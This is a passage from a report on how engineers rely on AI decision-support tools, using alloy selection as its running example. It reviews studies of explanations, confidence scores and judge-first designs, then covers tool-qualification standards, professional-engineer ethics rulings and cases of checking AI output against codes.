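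### When trust falls and reliance doesn't

In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed studies of AI advice in risky situations and found that falls in reported trust did not consistently lead to matching changes in reliance. A firm therefore may not be able to monitor both with a quick questionnaire.

There is little evidence on how stated trust differs from behaviour. The review covers six studies, none of them about engineering design, and only one deliberately exposed people to AI errors and then observed their behaviour. In that experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), reliance fell less than trust ratings did, and over-reliance persisted. A second study raised the risk instead of introducing errors, and stated trust again changed more than behaviour. The sizes of the two changes are also hard to compare,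 because nobody knows how many percentage points acceptance should fall when trust falls by one point on a rating scale.

Sometimes an engineer should rely on a tool as much as before even though her trust in it has fallen. The €400 check on the bracket's alloy is worth its cost if the tool's error rate is above 1.5%. If her estimate of that rate rises from 3% to 6%, her trust has fallen a good deal, but she should have been checking already and should carry on. If her estimate rises from 1% to 2%, her trust has fallen much less, but she should start checking. Unchanged reliance despite falling trust is a sign of over-reliance only if her estimate has crossed a threshold like this one.

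In October 2026, Benk and Sokol raised the more basic objection that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different things but measure them in largely the same way. Researchers typically vary the AI's accuracy and count how often people follow it. A study that infers trust from reliance can't show whether trust causes reliance, or whether the two differ.

Benk and Sokol also point out that calibration needs a stable standard of what counts as good advice, and that using an AI may change that standard. For example, an engineer might start out prioritising weight, see that the tool displays a price beside every alloy, and choose the cheapest. The tool then appears to have served her well, judged by preferences it helped to create. They argue that a more exact mathematical definition of reliance wouldn't solve this, because it would treat the user's preferences as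 known.

### What a sound field study would record

None of these surveys links an engineer's answers to the alloys she approved and what happened to them. Fike and colleagues recommend recording how often people accept or override advice and how long they take, over repeated use. For a short-listing tool, a field study would need to record more than that for each job:

- **Before the list appears:** the requirements, their priorities, and any alloys the engineer already has in mind
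- **The short-list:** every candidate in order, the reasons given, the version of the tool, and the candidates ranked just below the cut
- **The checks:** which alloy and property each one covered, who did it, how long it took and what it found
- **The choice:** the alloy she approved, including any from outside the list, and why she rejected the others
- **The outcome:** results from design reviews, laboratory tests, production and service, with dates

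The first record can show whether the tool changed her choice or her priorities. A short trust questionnaire every few months would show whether changes in trust come before changes in checking.

Because rejected alloys never go into brackets, the researchers would have to send a random sample of the rejected alloys to the laboratory along with the approved ones. To estimate omissions, they could ask a second engineer to repeat the search without the tool on a random sample of the same jobs.

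The study would also have to be large. If the tool's first choice is unsuitable 8% of the time, 500 jobs would include about 40 unsuitable first choices. If engineers rejected 30 of them, their detection rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. At an error rate of 2%, the same precision would take 2,000 jobs. Testing every first choice at €400 each would cost €200,000 for the 500 jobs. Testing a random 100 would cost less but find only about eight unsuitable alloys. Planting known errors would also be cheaper, but it would measure detection only for the kinds of error the researchers planted.

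Engineers who know that someone is recording their checks may check more than usual. Researchers could reduce this effect by collecting data, with the engineers' consent, from systems they already use, and by continuing until the novelty wears off. A study of a year or two would still end before most slow cracks appear, so researchers would need to keep the records and return to them as the brackets age.

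## Whether explanations, confidence scores and decision order improve reliance

What an engineer checks depends partly on what the tool shows her and when. Its makers can add reasons, source links or confidence scores. They can also design it to ask for her choice before showing its recommendation, or to give her evidence instead of a recommendation.

A measure that simply makes her accept fewer suggestions will reduce over-reliance, but it will also make her reject more good alloys.

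### Explanations and source links

The reason a tool gives for recommending an alloy can make the recommendation more convincing without making it easier to check. An "excellent balance of strength and corrosion resistance" sounds expert, but the engineer can't quickly check it, and the tool could give the same reason for a bad alloy. If the tool instead gives a yield strength of 320 MPa and links to the right row of a data sheet, she can compare the two figures in a minute. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the explanations that reduced over-reliance were the ones that made checking much easier.

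Many AI explanations show which parts of the input influenced the answer. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 200 people online worked out a person's profession from a short biography, with suggestions from an AI. Such explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the biographies were easy and participants mostly agreed. They helped less as the biographies got harder, and tended to increase over-reliance when the biographies were hardest. They had no significant effect in a second experiment, in which 34 people identified images.

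People probably need some idea of the answer before they can use such an explanation. If the tool shows that it ranked the options by density and price, an engineer who knows the bracket will face salt air will notice that corrosion is missing, but a novice may see only two sensible criteria. Explanations based on similar past designs had no detectable effect in the jet-engine bracket experiment either.

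More detailed explanations helped people diagnose simulated spacecraft faults. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent called Daphne, which shares its name with the assistant that NASA engineers used to plan satellite missions. In one session, Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, and in the other it gave numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the detailed version helped particularly in those cases.

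This seems to contradict Zhang's finding that explanations fail when decisions are hard. But people may be able to check a detailed justification against the spacecraft's readings, which they can't do with a list of influential words. The two versions of Daphne differed in both numbers and justifications, so either could have caused the improvement. Better performance could also mean that people accepted fewer wrong diagnoses, more right ones, or both.

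Visual explanations can mislead even people who know the technology. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) built LinkQ, a system in which a language model turns a question into a formal query and runs it on a knowledge graph. LinkQ displays the query, a diagram of its path through the graph, and a live diagram of the model's current stage. In an earlier test, LinkQ answered between 54% and 92% of questions correctly, depending on the question type.

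Fourteen practitioners with experience of knowledge graphs and language models tried LinkQ. The researchers warned them that it made mistakes, but they still tended to believe its wrong answers. When it gave *Gladiator* as the best-picture winner for 2023, one participant thought the film was too old but guessed that the recent sequel might explain the answer. Participants who knew knowledge graphs well studied the diagram of the query and generally believed the answer if the diagram looked right.

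Li and colleagues suspect that the live diagram, which participants liked best, did the most to create false confidence. The study can't confirm this because nobody used LinkQ without the diagrams. For alloys, a diagram could create false confidence by showing that the tool applied every limit in the right order, even if the strength in its database is wrong.

LinkQ's source links were more useful for checking answers. Seven of the 14 practitioners followed links to confirm answers, and five compared answers with related facts in the graph. Four accepted answers without checking them. People were less confident in an answer when they couldn't trace it to a source. The study doesn't report how many wrong answers the links exposed.

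A link saves the most time if it opens at the exact value and shows the test temperature and heat treatment. Suppose a list gives five properties for each of five alloys. If each value takes two minutes to check with a direct link and ten minutes without one, checking all 25 takes 50 minutes instead of more than four hours. The link won't help if the source is wrong or if the alloy's weakness is in a property that isn't listed.

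### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. For example, about 80% of the alloys that the tool gives a score of 80% should turn out to be suitable.

Calibrated confidence scores help an engineer decide which alloys to check only if unsuitable alloys get lower scores than suitable ones. If the tool is right 92% of the time and gives every alloy a score of 92%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but give the engineer no reason to check one alloy rather than another.

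She also has to compare the score with the cost of a mistake. The €400 check on the bracket's alloy breaks even at an error rate of 1.5%, so it is worth making for any alloy that scores below 98.5%. Even at a score of 95%, the check would save €1,350 on average. A label like "high confidence" is too vague for this decision because it could cover both 95% and 99%.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested confidence labels on 184 members of the public. For each of 20 logic puzzles, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. The label matched the AI's accuracy on eight puzzles (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

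After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted, but by only 2 points when it was the wrong way round. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% of the puzzles right, so a rise of 20 points from there would take them to about 46%.

The labels affected both kinds of error:

- **Over-reliance.** People were more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one when the AI expressed high confidence. The researchers' index of this error was 0.46 with high confidence and 0.14 with low confidence.
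- **Under-reliance.** People were more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI gave the right one with low confidence. The index of this error was 5.96 with low confidence and 0.53 with high confidence.

An index above 1 means that people made the error more often than they avoided it. Most people therefore kept their correct answers even when the AI was confidently wrong, but they usually rejected its correct answers when it expressed low confidence. An engineer may likewise reject more good alloys because of low scores than she accepts bad ones because of high scores.

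Fregosi and colleagues used "calibrated" to describe single answers, which is unusual. If a tool gives 100 alloys a confidence score of 80% and 20 turn out to be unsuitable, its scores are calibrated in the usual sense, but by their definition those 20 would count as miscalibrated. Scores calibrated in the usual sense would therefore include some of the cases that barely helped people, so the gain would be smaller than 20 points. Everyone also saw the same labels on the same puzzles, so differences in difficulty between puzzles may account for part of the gap.

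In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues asked 126 people to identify cities from photos with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw confidence scores that averaged 70%, matching the AI's accuracy. A second group saw scores that were too low, and a third saw scores that were too high.

| | Scores averaged 60% | Scores averaged 70% | Scores averaged 80% |
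|---|---|---|---|
| Share of advice adopted | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

Confidence scores that were too high increased the researchers' measure of over-reliance from 28% to 41%, and scores that were too low increased their measure of under-reliance from 73% to 83%. A ten-point difference in the average score therefore removed almost half the benefit of the advice.

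Only 26% of people who saw inflated confidence scores realised that the scores were too high, and only 29% of those who saw deflated scores realised that they were too low. Such errors are hard to notice from experience, because estimating a 70% accuracy rate to within ten points takes about 80 cases, or a year and a half at one case a week.

In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI's confidence scores were too high or too low and gave them feedback on each answer. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI accepted its bad advice less often, but they also rejected more of its good advice, and their results didn't improve. Telling an engineer that the tool's scores are ten points too high may only make her distrust the alloys it short-lists. Correcting the scores before she sees them would be better.

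### How finely to show uncertainty

A tool can attach one confidence score to a whole answer or mark the doubtful parts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested these options on 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person judged eight answers to medical questions, four right and four wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty, one saw a single score for each answer, one saw a score for each reasoning step, and one saw uncertain words shaded in red.

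Marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often (73% of cases, compared with 67% for the group shown no uncertainty). They accepted more wrong answers (57% compared with 52%) and rejected fewer right ones (11% compared with 17%). Because half the answers were wrong, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy stayed the same. With a more reliable AI, the same increase in agreement would have improved accuracy.

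People checked the AI's answers less when they saw an uncertainty score for each step. They followed links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Accuracy was almost the same in both groups, at about 65%. The people who saw scores searched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so the scores may have helped them choose what to check. The drop in checking is still worrying, because the AI can be wrong even when it shows little uncertainty.

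None of the three displays improved accuracy. They differed in format as well as level of detail, since the single score appeared as a bar, the step scores as an interactive diagram and the word scores as shaded text. The researchers also calculated the word scores differently, from the probability that the model assigned to each word. That probability partly measures how predictable the wording is, and it can be high for a word in a false statement.

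For an alloy, it makes most sense to give a confidence score for each property. From a single score of 85%, the engineer can't tell whether to look up the strength or test for corrosion, and shading individual words by confidence would be little better. Scores of 98% for strength and 70% for resistance to salt air would help her decide what to check, if both were calibrated.

### Judging first and forced pauses

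Another approach is to make engineers think before they see the recommendation. The tool can prompt them for their own choice first, delay its advice, or show it only on request. They then have something to compare with the tool's answer and are less likely to start from its top-ranked option.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier experiments in which people made their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. This reduced over-reliance on wrong recommendations. But in studies of radiologists, those who read the X-ray first were less likely to use the AI's advice even when it was more accurate. This under-reliance may be a particular risk with experts, who have more confidence in their first answer.

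One study found no significant difference in accuracy between people who judged before seeing the AI's answer and people who saw it first, although those who judged first were more likely to revise their answers. Judging first didn't prevent over-reliance in the logic-puzzle and photo experiments, where everyone did so.

These methods slow users down and lower their opinion of the AI. Le and colleagues report that people who saw the recommendation first decided faster, felt more confident and rated the AI as more useful. Forced pauses, 30 seconds long in one design, reduced over-reliance but also trust. Zhang notes that users dislike the pauses. An engineer who dislikes a pause can also use it for something other than thinking about the decision.

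At €100 an hour, a 30-second pause costs less than €1, which is negligible. Judging before seeing the tool's shortlist costs more, but the engineer doesn't need to run a full search of her own. She could spend five minutes, or about €8, writing down the alloys she already has in mind. This gives her some protection against adopting the tool's first choice, and an early sign if its shortlist leaves out a good option.

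In Zhang's interviews, pilots said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they also didn't want to ask each time whether it was right. Reviewing a finished recommendation would add to the work of making the decision. Zhang concludes that an AI should help with the steps that lead to a decision and offer a recommendation only towards the end.

For the bracket, that would mean working through the limits with the engineer before ranking the remaining alloys. She might still become complacent. In another of Zhang's experiments, 47 people made 50 decisions with an AI, and they over-relied on it more often as they went on. Splitting the work into ten short sessions didn't prevent this.

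### Evidence for and against each option

A tool can also withhold its recommendation and show the evidence for and against every option. One way to measure this is the weight of evidence, which compares how common a feature is among suitable and unsuitable options:

weight = ln(share of suitable options with the feature ÷ share of unsuitable options with it)

Suppose 60% of the alloys that lasted in marine brackets had passed a salt-spray test, compared with 20% of those that cracked. Passing the test then has a weight of ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, in the alloy's favour. Failing it has a weight of ln(0.4/0.8), or about −0.7, which counts against the alloy. The tool can add the weights for different features if the features are independent. If two tests measure nearly the same thing, adding both weights counts the same evidence twice.

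Le and colleagues tested this approach with 302 people online, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The model's recommendation was wrong for half of the houses. One group saw the recommendation and the evidence for it, one saw only that evidence, and one saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels.

| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for one hidden answer | Evidence for and against all options |
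|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing evidence for every option reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and increased under-reliance by about 7, and people did not take significantly longer. Two of the groups saw no recommendation, so their rates show how often people's answers matched the model's hidden answer or differed from it. People also did slightly better on a measure that rewards being confident when right and doubtful when wrong.

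Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much each kind of mistake costs. With a tool that is wrong 8% of the time, the same changes would lead engineers to accept 1.6 fewer bad alloys per 100 recommendations but reject 6.1 more good ones, so total mistakes would rise. The change would still save about €250 per recommendation if accepting a bad alloy costs €30,000 and rejecting a good one costs €4,000. If the two mistakes cost the same, the change would be worthwhile only for a tool that was wrong more than 24% of the time.

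Evidence can still mislead people. In a smaller study where people explained their choices, the evidence for one house pointed strongly to the wrong price, and everyone who saw evidence for all the price options chose that price. A database that listed the wrong strength for an alloy would produce equally misleading evidence. Three prices are also much easier to compare than five alloys with several properties each.

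### Conversation or dashboard

An engineer can get the same information by asking a chatbot questions or by reading tables and graphs on a dashboard. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* compared the two in a study of 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries, who used data about machines to complete three tasks of increasing difficulty.

The chatbot took less mental effort, but its advantage shrank as the tasks got harder. On the easiest task, the managers took 81 seconds with the chatbot and 118 with the dashboard. On the hardest, they took 380 seconds with the chatbot and 339 with the dashboard, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Neither interface was more accurate overall. On the hardest task, accuracy was about 47% with the chatbot and 50% with the dashboard.

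The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's answers alone than on the dashboard's. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could check its answer with another analytical tool. These are stated intentions, so they don't show whether either interface reduced over-reliance or under-reliance.

The chatbot used GPT-4o, an old model, but even with a better model, engineers would still have to remember and compare facts across several messages. Chat is convenient for looking up an alloy's density, but an engineer comparing five alloys on five properties will probably want a table that stays on the screen.

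### Warnings that respond to estimated trust

A permanent warning that AI can make mistakes is easy to ignore. Some researchers have therefore built systems that estimate how much a person trusts the AI and intervene when that trust seems too high or too low. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) tested this approach with 15 people who used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks.

The system scored the person's trust and the AI's trustworthiness from 0 to 1. If trust exceeded trustworthiness by more than a set margin, between 0.06 and 0.08, the system prompted the person to verify the output carefully. If trust was lower by the same margin, it encouraged the person to rely on the AI. An observer sometimes secretly added a flaw to the AI's response or had the AI correct or explain it.

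The warnings had little visible effect. On 26 occasions, the system estimated that someone trusted the AI too much and showed only the warning, and estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of them. When the AI was also told to correct or explain itself, estimated trust usually changed, but it rose 14 times and fell only five. An extra explanation could therefore make over-reliance worse.

The scores were also doubtful. The system estimated trust mainly from whether people accepted the AI's responses, which measures reliance rather than trust. It set the AI's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, the model's score on a general knowledge test, so every session began with the person apparently trusting the AI too little. A good score on general questions is also weak evidence that a tool can predict corrosion in a bracket.

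The study had no comparison group and wasn't designed to test whether the warnings worked. Ding and colleagues conclude that the system should react to the evidence rather than to the difference between two summary scores. To show the engineer what to check, a materials tool could warn her when two data sheets give different strengths for an alloy, or when all the alloy's test results are from a warmer environment than the bracket's.

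### Applying the measures to the five alloys

For the bracket, the engineer could start by writing down her limits and the alloys she already has in mind. The tool would then show its five candidates in an unranked table, with the evidence for and against each. Every value would link to its source, and every property would have its own confidence score. After she made a provisional choice, the tool would show its ranking and warnings about specific conflicts in the data.

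Nobody has tested this combination, and little of the evidence for its parts comes from engineers.

| Measure | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past designs as explanations | None detected | None detected | Mostly students, a few working professionals |
| Showing which inputs mattered | Lower for easy decisions only | Not clear | Lay people |
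| Source links | Not measured | Not measured | Knowledge-graph practitioners |
| Accurate confidence scores | Lower than with inflated scores | Lower than with deflated scores | Lay people |
| Uncertainty for each step | No clear change | No clear change | Lay people |
| Judging first | Lower | Higher in studies of radiologists | Lay people and radiologists |
| Evidence for and against | Lower | Higher | Lay people |
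| Warnings based on estimated trust | Little visible effect | Little visible effect | 15 people, some with relevant expertise |

Direct source links have the strongest case because they make a useful check easier and don't require the engineer to rely on the tool's rating of its own output. Confidence scores are worth adding only if the firm has enough past cases to show that they are calibrated for the property in question. The firm probably doesn't have enough for slow cracking in salt air, so the table should list that risk as unknown instead of giving a number.

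A firm could test one of these measures by using it for a random half of its jobs and planting unsuitable alloys in both halves. For house prices, over-reliance fell from 74% to 53% when people saw evidence for and against, while under-reliance rose from 18% to 24%. If the effects were the same for alloys, about 85 planted alloys in each half would give the firm an 80% chance of detecting the fall in over-reliance. Detecting the rise in under-reliance would take about 600 suitable alloys in each half. A small trial could therefore detect the fall in over-reliance but miss the rise in under-reliance.

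## How engineering standards and professional duty set the amount of checking

An engineer in a regulated industry can't always decide for herself how much to check. In the earlier example, a salt-air test on the bracket's alloy cost €1,500 and saved €1,080 on average, so by the break-even rule she would skip it. But if the certification rules require the test, she has to run it, however good she thinks the tool is. Such rules exist partly because a failure can hurt people who had no say in whether to test.

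Two standards, one for vehicle electronics and one for aircraft software, set out how much proof a software tool needs before engineers rely on it in development. Neither covers choosing an alloy, but their logic is still useful for short-lists.

### Cars: what would catch the tool's errors

ISO 26262 is the international standard for preventing harm from faulty electronics in road vehicles. Part 8, *Road vehicles* (2018), includes rules on confidence in software tools. It applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. ISO has marked this edition for revision.

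Engineers give each tool two ratings. The first, tool impact (TI), is TI2 if an error in the tool could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and TI1 if it couldn't. Most tools get TI2, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, because they can introduce errors or fail to detect them. The second, tool error detection (TD), is how confident the engineers are that something will prevent or catch the error. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*, it is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for all other cases. Together, the two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

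| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no further proof. If the tool is at TCL2 or TCL3, the firm has to qualify it, which means collecting evidence that it is fit for this use. itemis' *Tool Qualification* lists the permitted methods, including a record of successful use, an evaluation of how the makers developed the tool, and tests of the tool.

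The table doesn't include the tool's error rate, so a tool that is often wrong can still be rated TCL1 if later checks are very likely to catch its errors. The level also depends on how a project uses the tool, so the same software can be rated TCL1 in one project and TCL3 in another.

The ratings do not define "high confidence" numerically. If a tool is wrong 8% of the time, checks that find 90% of errors miss eight per 1,000 jobs, and checks that find 99% miss 0.8. Two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether finding 90% is enough for TD1.

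### Aircraft: whether anyone verifies the output

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, and its companion DO-330 covers tool qualification. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) recognises them as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to comply with the airworthiness rules for software.

A tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from a user group called the Forum for Aeronautical Software, gives the example of a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Projects typically leave the compiler unqualified because they test the software it produces.

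If a tool does need qualification, the amount of evidence depends on the harm an error could do. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* sets out three criteria:

- **Criterion 1.** The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2.** The tool automates a check and could miss an error, and engineers use its result to justify dropping or reducing a different check or a development step.
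- **Criterion 3.** The tool could miss an error, but engineers don't use its result to justify dropping anything else.

The criterion and the software's criticality, from A (highest) to D, determine the tool qualification level (TQL).

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

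Tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1) has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. Most tools fall at TQL-5, where the firm needs no documents about how the tool was developed. Criterion 2, which covers tools used to justify dropping another check, is stricter than criterion 3 for the two most critical kinds of software. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that DO-178C relies on several verification filters, and such a tool removes one of them.

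### What the same logic implies for the bracket

These rules apply to an alloy short-list only by analogy. Pothon notes that other fields may use DO-330 but must define their own criteria, so a firm using it for alloys would have to write its own. The table shows how the same tool might need very different amounts of proof.

| What the firm does with the list | Nearest aviation case | Proof the tool needs |
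|---|---|---|
| Runs every required check on the alloy it approves | Output verified | Little or none |
| Drops the data-sheet lookup because the tool compares those values itself | Criterion 3 | Some |
| Drops the salt-air test because the tool has checked the corrosion ratings | Criterion 2 | More |
| Puts the tool's first choice on the drawing unchecked | Criterion 1 | Most |

In the first row, the firm doesn't need to know the tool's error rate, which an engineer might need four years of weekly use to estimate. In the third, it would need evidence that the tool's corrosion ratings are a good substitute for the test. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models in systems engineering, on the grounds that safety-critical industries already accept uncertified tools if qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process.

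The verification has to be independent of the tool. An engineer who confirms an alloy's strength in the tool's own database will repeat any error there. A second language model may not be independent. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites research that found substantially correlated errors among more than 350 language models, even between models from different providers.

None of these rows covers the alloys that the tool left out. If the firm accepts those exclusions unchecked, they are in effect decisions made by the tool. A safety standard would usually do little to address this, because a good alloy that is never used in a bracket can't crack in service.

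A tool's exclusion of an option can affect safety if the firm draws a conclusion from it. Suppose the tool finds no bracket alloy that meets both the weight limit and the requirement for resistance to cracking, so the firm relaxes the cracking requirement. If the tool wrongly excluded an alloy that met both, the firm has needlessly accepted a bracket that is less resistant to cracking. The firm should therefore verify the search before changing the requirement.

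Fast simulation tools raise the same problem. The Aerospace Technology Institute's *AI for Aerospace* (2026) describes a car case study in which an airflow model from the company BeyondMath took 1.5 minutes, while a conventional simulation took 24 hours. The model's result was within 2% of a detailed simulation's. Engineers can use the model to screen many designs, then use conventional methods to validate the ones they select. They don't validate the rejected designs this way, and a 2% error could reverse the order of two designs that differ by 1%.

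### What an engineer's approval commits her to

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer seals documents to show that she was in charge of the work. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a case opinion on ethics from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), concerns Engineer A, an environmental engineer whose mentor had retired. Without the mentor's reviews, Engineer A used AI to draft a report on a contaminant and to prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure.

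Engineer A checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations. The society's ethics board concluded that using AI to draft the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had acted unethically by sealing them without staying in charge of the work. The board accepted how Engineer A had checked the report, but criticised Engineer A for uploading the client's private information without permission and leaving out technical citations.

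The board wrote that AI-generated technical work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny" as human work. A firm that hardly checks its junior engineers' work could meet this standard with little checking. The board's definition of "responsible charge" is stricter, because an engineer must be actively engaged from conception to completion, and reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them isn't enough.

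So testing the five alloys for the bracket may not fulfil the engineer's duty. The board compares using AI to directing an intern, and says the engineer should set the guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the results. Setting the constraints herself also lets her include the months parked in humid air.

The opinion is less clear about disclosure. Its discussion describes the AI's contribution as significant enough to warrant disclosure, but it concludes that Engineer A had no obligation to tell the client unless the contract required it. Disclosure is useful inside a firm because a reviewer who knows that a tool chose the alloy can look for the errors that tool tends to make.

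NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* notes that these opinions are not legal advice, but state licensing boards can set binding rules. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors interpreted its state's rules in its 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. The guidelines tell licensed engineers to give AI only data they have verified, to avoid using it for work outside their competence, and to keep records of inputs, outputs and validation. Engineers must also be able to reproduce the AI's output without any AI program.

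That last requirement is easy to meet for a stress calculation but harder for a short-list. In the earlier example, searching by hand took 12 hours, and the whole job took 9 hours with the tool. If the engineer repeated the search by hand every time, the job would take 21 hours, compared with 16 without the tool. The guidelines require only that she be able to reproduce the output. A tool that showed which constraint removed which alloys would let her confirm this by repeating part of the screening.

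Industry advice is less strict. ACEC's *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024), written for US engineering firms, suggest that firms "will likely want to include human editing", such as independent review by the person in responsible charge. Many engineers who design manufactured products don't need a licence, because state laws often exempt work on an employer's own products. The bracket's designer may therefore never use a seal, and her firm's approval procedure would determine what her signature means.

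Responsibility could also extend to the people who make the tool. NSPE (2023) argues that anyone who designs, develops or oversees an AI system that directly affects public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This is a policy position, and it doesn't reduce the duty of the engineer who approves the bracket.

### Checking a heat pump against the electrical code

Some AI suggestions are easy to check because a code or a manufacturer has already set the limits. *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making*, a 2026 paper by Gass and Anne Lucietto, describes the wiring of a heat-pump system in a house, with two outdoor units, each on its own circuit. The designer asked an AI for breaker and wire sizes, then checked its answers against the US National Electrical Code and the manufacturer's data plates.

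| | AI's first answer | AI's revised answer | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker, larger unit | 25 A | 30 A | 30 A |
| Breaker, smaller unit | 20 A | 25 A | 25 A |
| Copper wire, both units | 12 gauge | 10 gauge (thicker) | 10 gauge |
| Wiring type | Ordinary indoor cable | Wire suitable for wet locations | Wire suitable for wet locations |

The data plate on the larger unit specified a circuit capacity of at least 22 amps and a breaker of no more than 30 amps. The AI's first choice of wire was generally limited to 20 amps in this application. In some answers the AI also suggested a single-pole breaker, although the 240-volt equipment needed a two-pole one.

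These first answers looked plausible because they matched common household practice. The AI corrected them only after the designer brought up the relevant code rule, the voltage or the outdoor location. Someone who didn't know that outdoor wiring needs protection from moisture might never have asked.

The designer's own check also had a weakness. The paper's table sizes the wire at 125% of the minimum on the data plate, but manufacturers normally include that margin in the minimum. Adding it again raises 22 amps to 27.5. This mistake is on the safe side, but misreading a standard can also lead an engineer to reject a sound option.

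The case is a teaching example about one installation, so it doesn't show how often such checks succeed, but it illustrates why rules make checking quicker. The designer could compare a breaker with a printed limit in a minute, whereas no data plate gives the number of years an alloy will last in humid air.

### Tracing a recommendation to its source

A later reviewer can repeat a check only if she can find out which things the first engineer compared. Bekele (2026), of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, asks in *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?* whether an engineer can trace an AI's calculation to a published standard, verify which equations it used and defend the result in a design review. He answers "not reliably".

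For the bracket, traceability means being able to follow the approved alloy back through the tests, data sheets and constraints to the original requirement. It also means recording the versions of the tool and its database, since either may change before anyone investigates a crack in the bracket. Even careful records can fail to make a result traceable. In the heat-pump paper, the table lists the AI's first breaker for the smaller unit as 20 amps, but the text reports a suggestion of 30 amps, above the manufacturer's limit of 25. A reader can't tell whether the AI's first answer exceeded the limit.

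A traceable answer can still be wrong. The Aerospace Technology Institute, which funds British research, wants AI design outputs to be "technically valid, not merely plausible". For manufacturing and assembly, it suggests that companies first build confidence on less valuable parts that aren't critical to safety, "such as bracketry". That is sensible for many brackets, but the A380's wing brackets show that a firm should judge how critical a part is by its function rather than its name.

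Tan proposes deciding, for each piece of engineering work, whether to use AI and what evidence its output needs. Some work would involve no AI. For the rest, the evidence might come from an automatic check, a statistical test on past cases or an authorised engineer's judgment, depending on the work. If the evidence falls short, the firm would use a fallback it had chosen in advance.

Tan tried this on the structural analysis of a section of wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. The analysis had 17 tasks, and Tan set the criteria and tools before starting. An AI wrote a program to generate the spar's geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt.

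The stress results were then favourable, but some still didn't pass. A stress analysis divides the part into a mesh of small elements, and engineers repeat it with a finer mesh to see whether the answer stops changing significantly. For some criteria there wasn't enough evidence that it had, so the procedure required an engineer to judge them. Without a rule written in advance, an engineer in a hurry could easily have accepted the favourable results.

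Tan also distinguishes whether a check is sound from whether it tests the right thing. All 23 checks could be correct and still leave out part of what the spar has to do. Someone has to approve how the requirements were turned into checks, but that approval doesn't prove that the checks cover everything required.

### When a required sign-off becomes a formality

A signature does not show how thoroughly the signer checked, and an engineer under time pressure might only glance at the list, even when a check is required.

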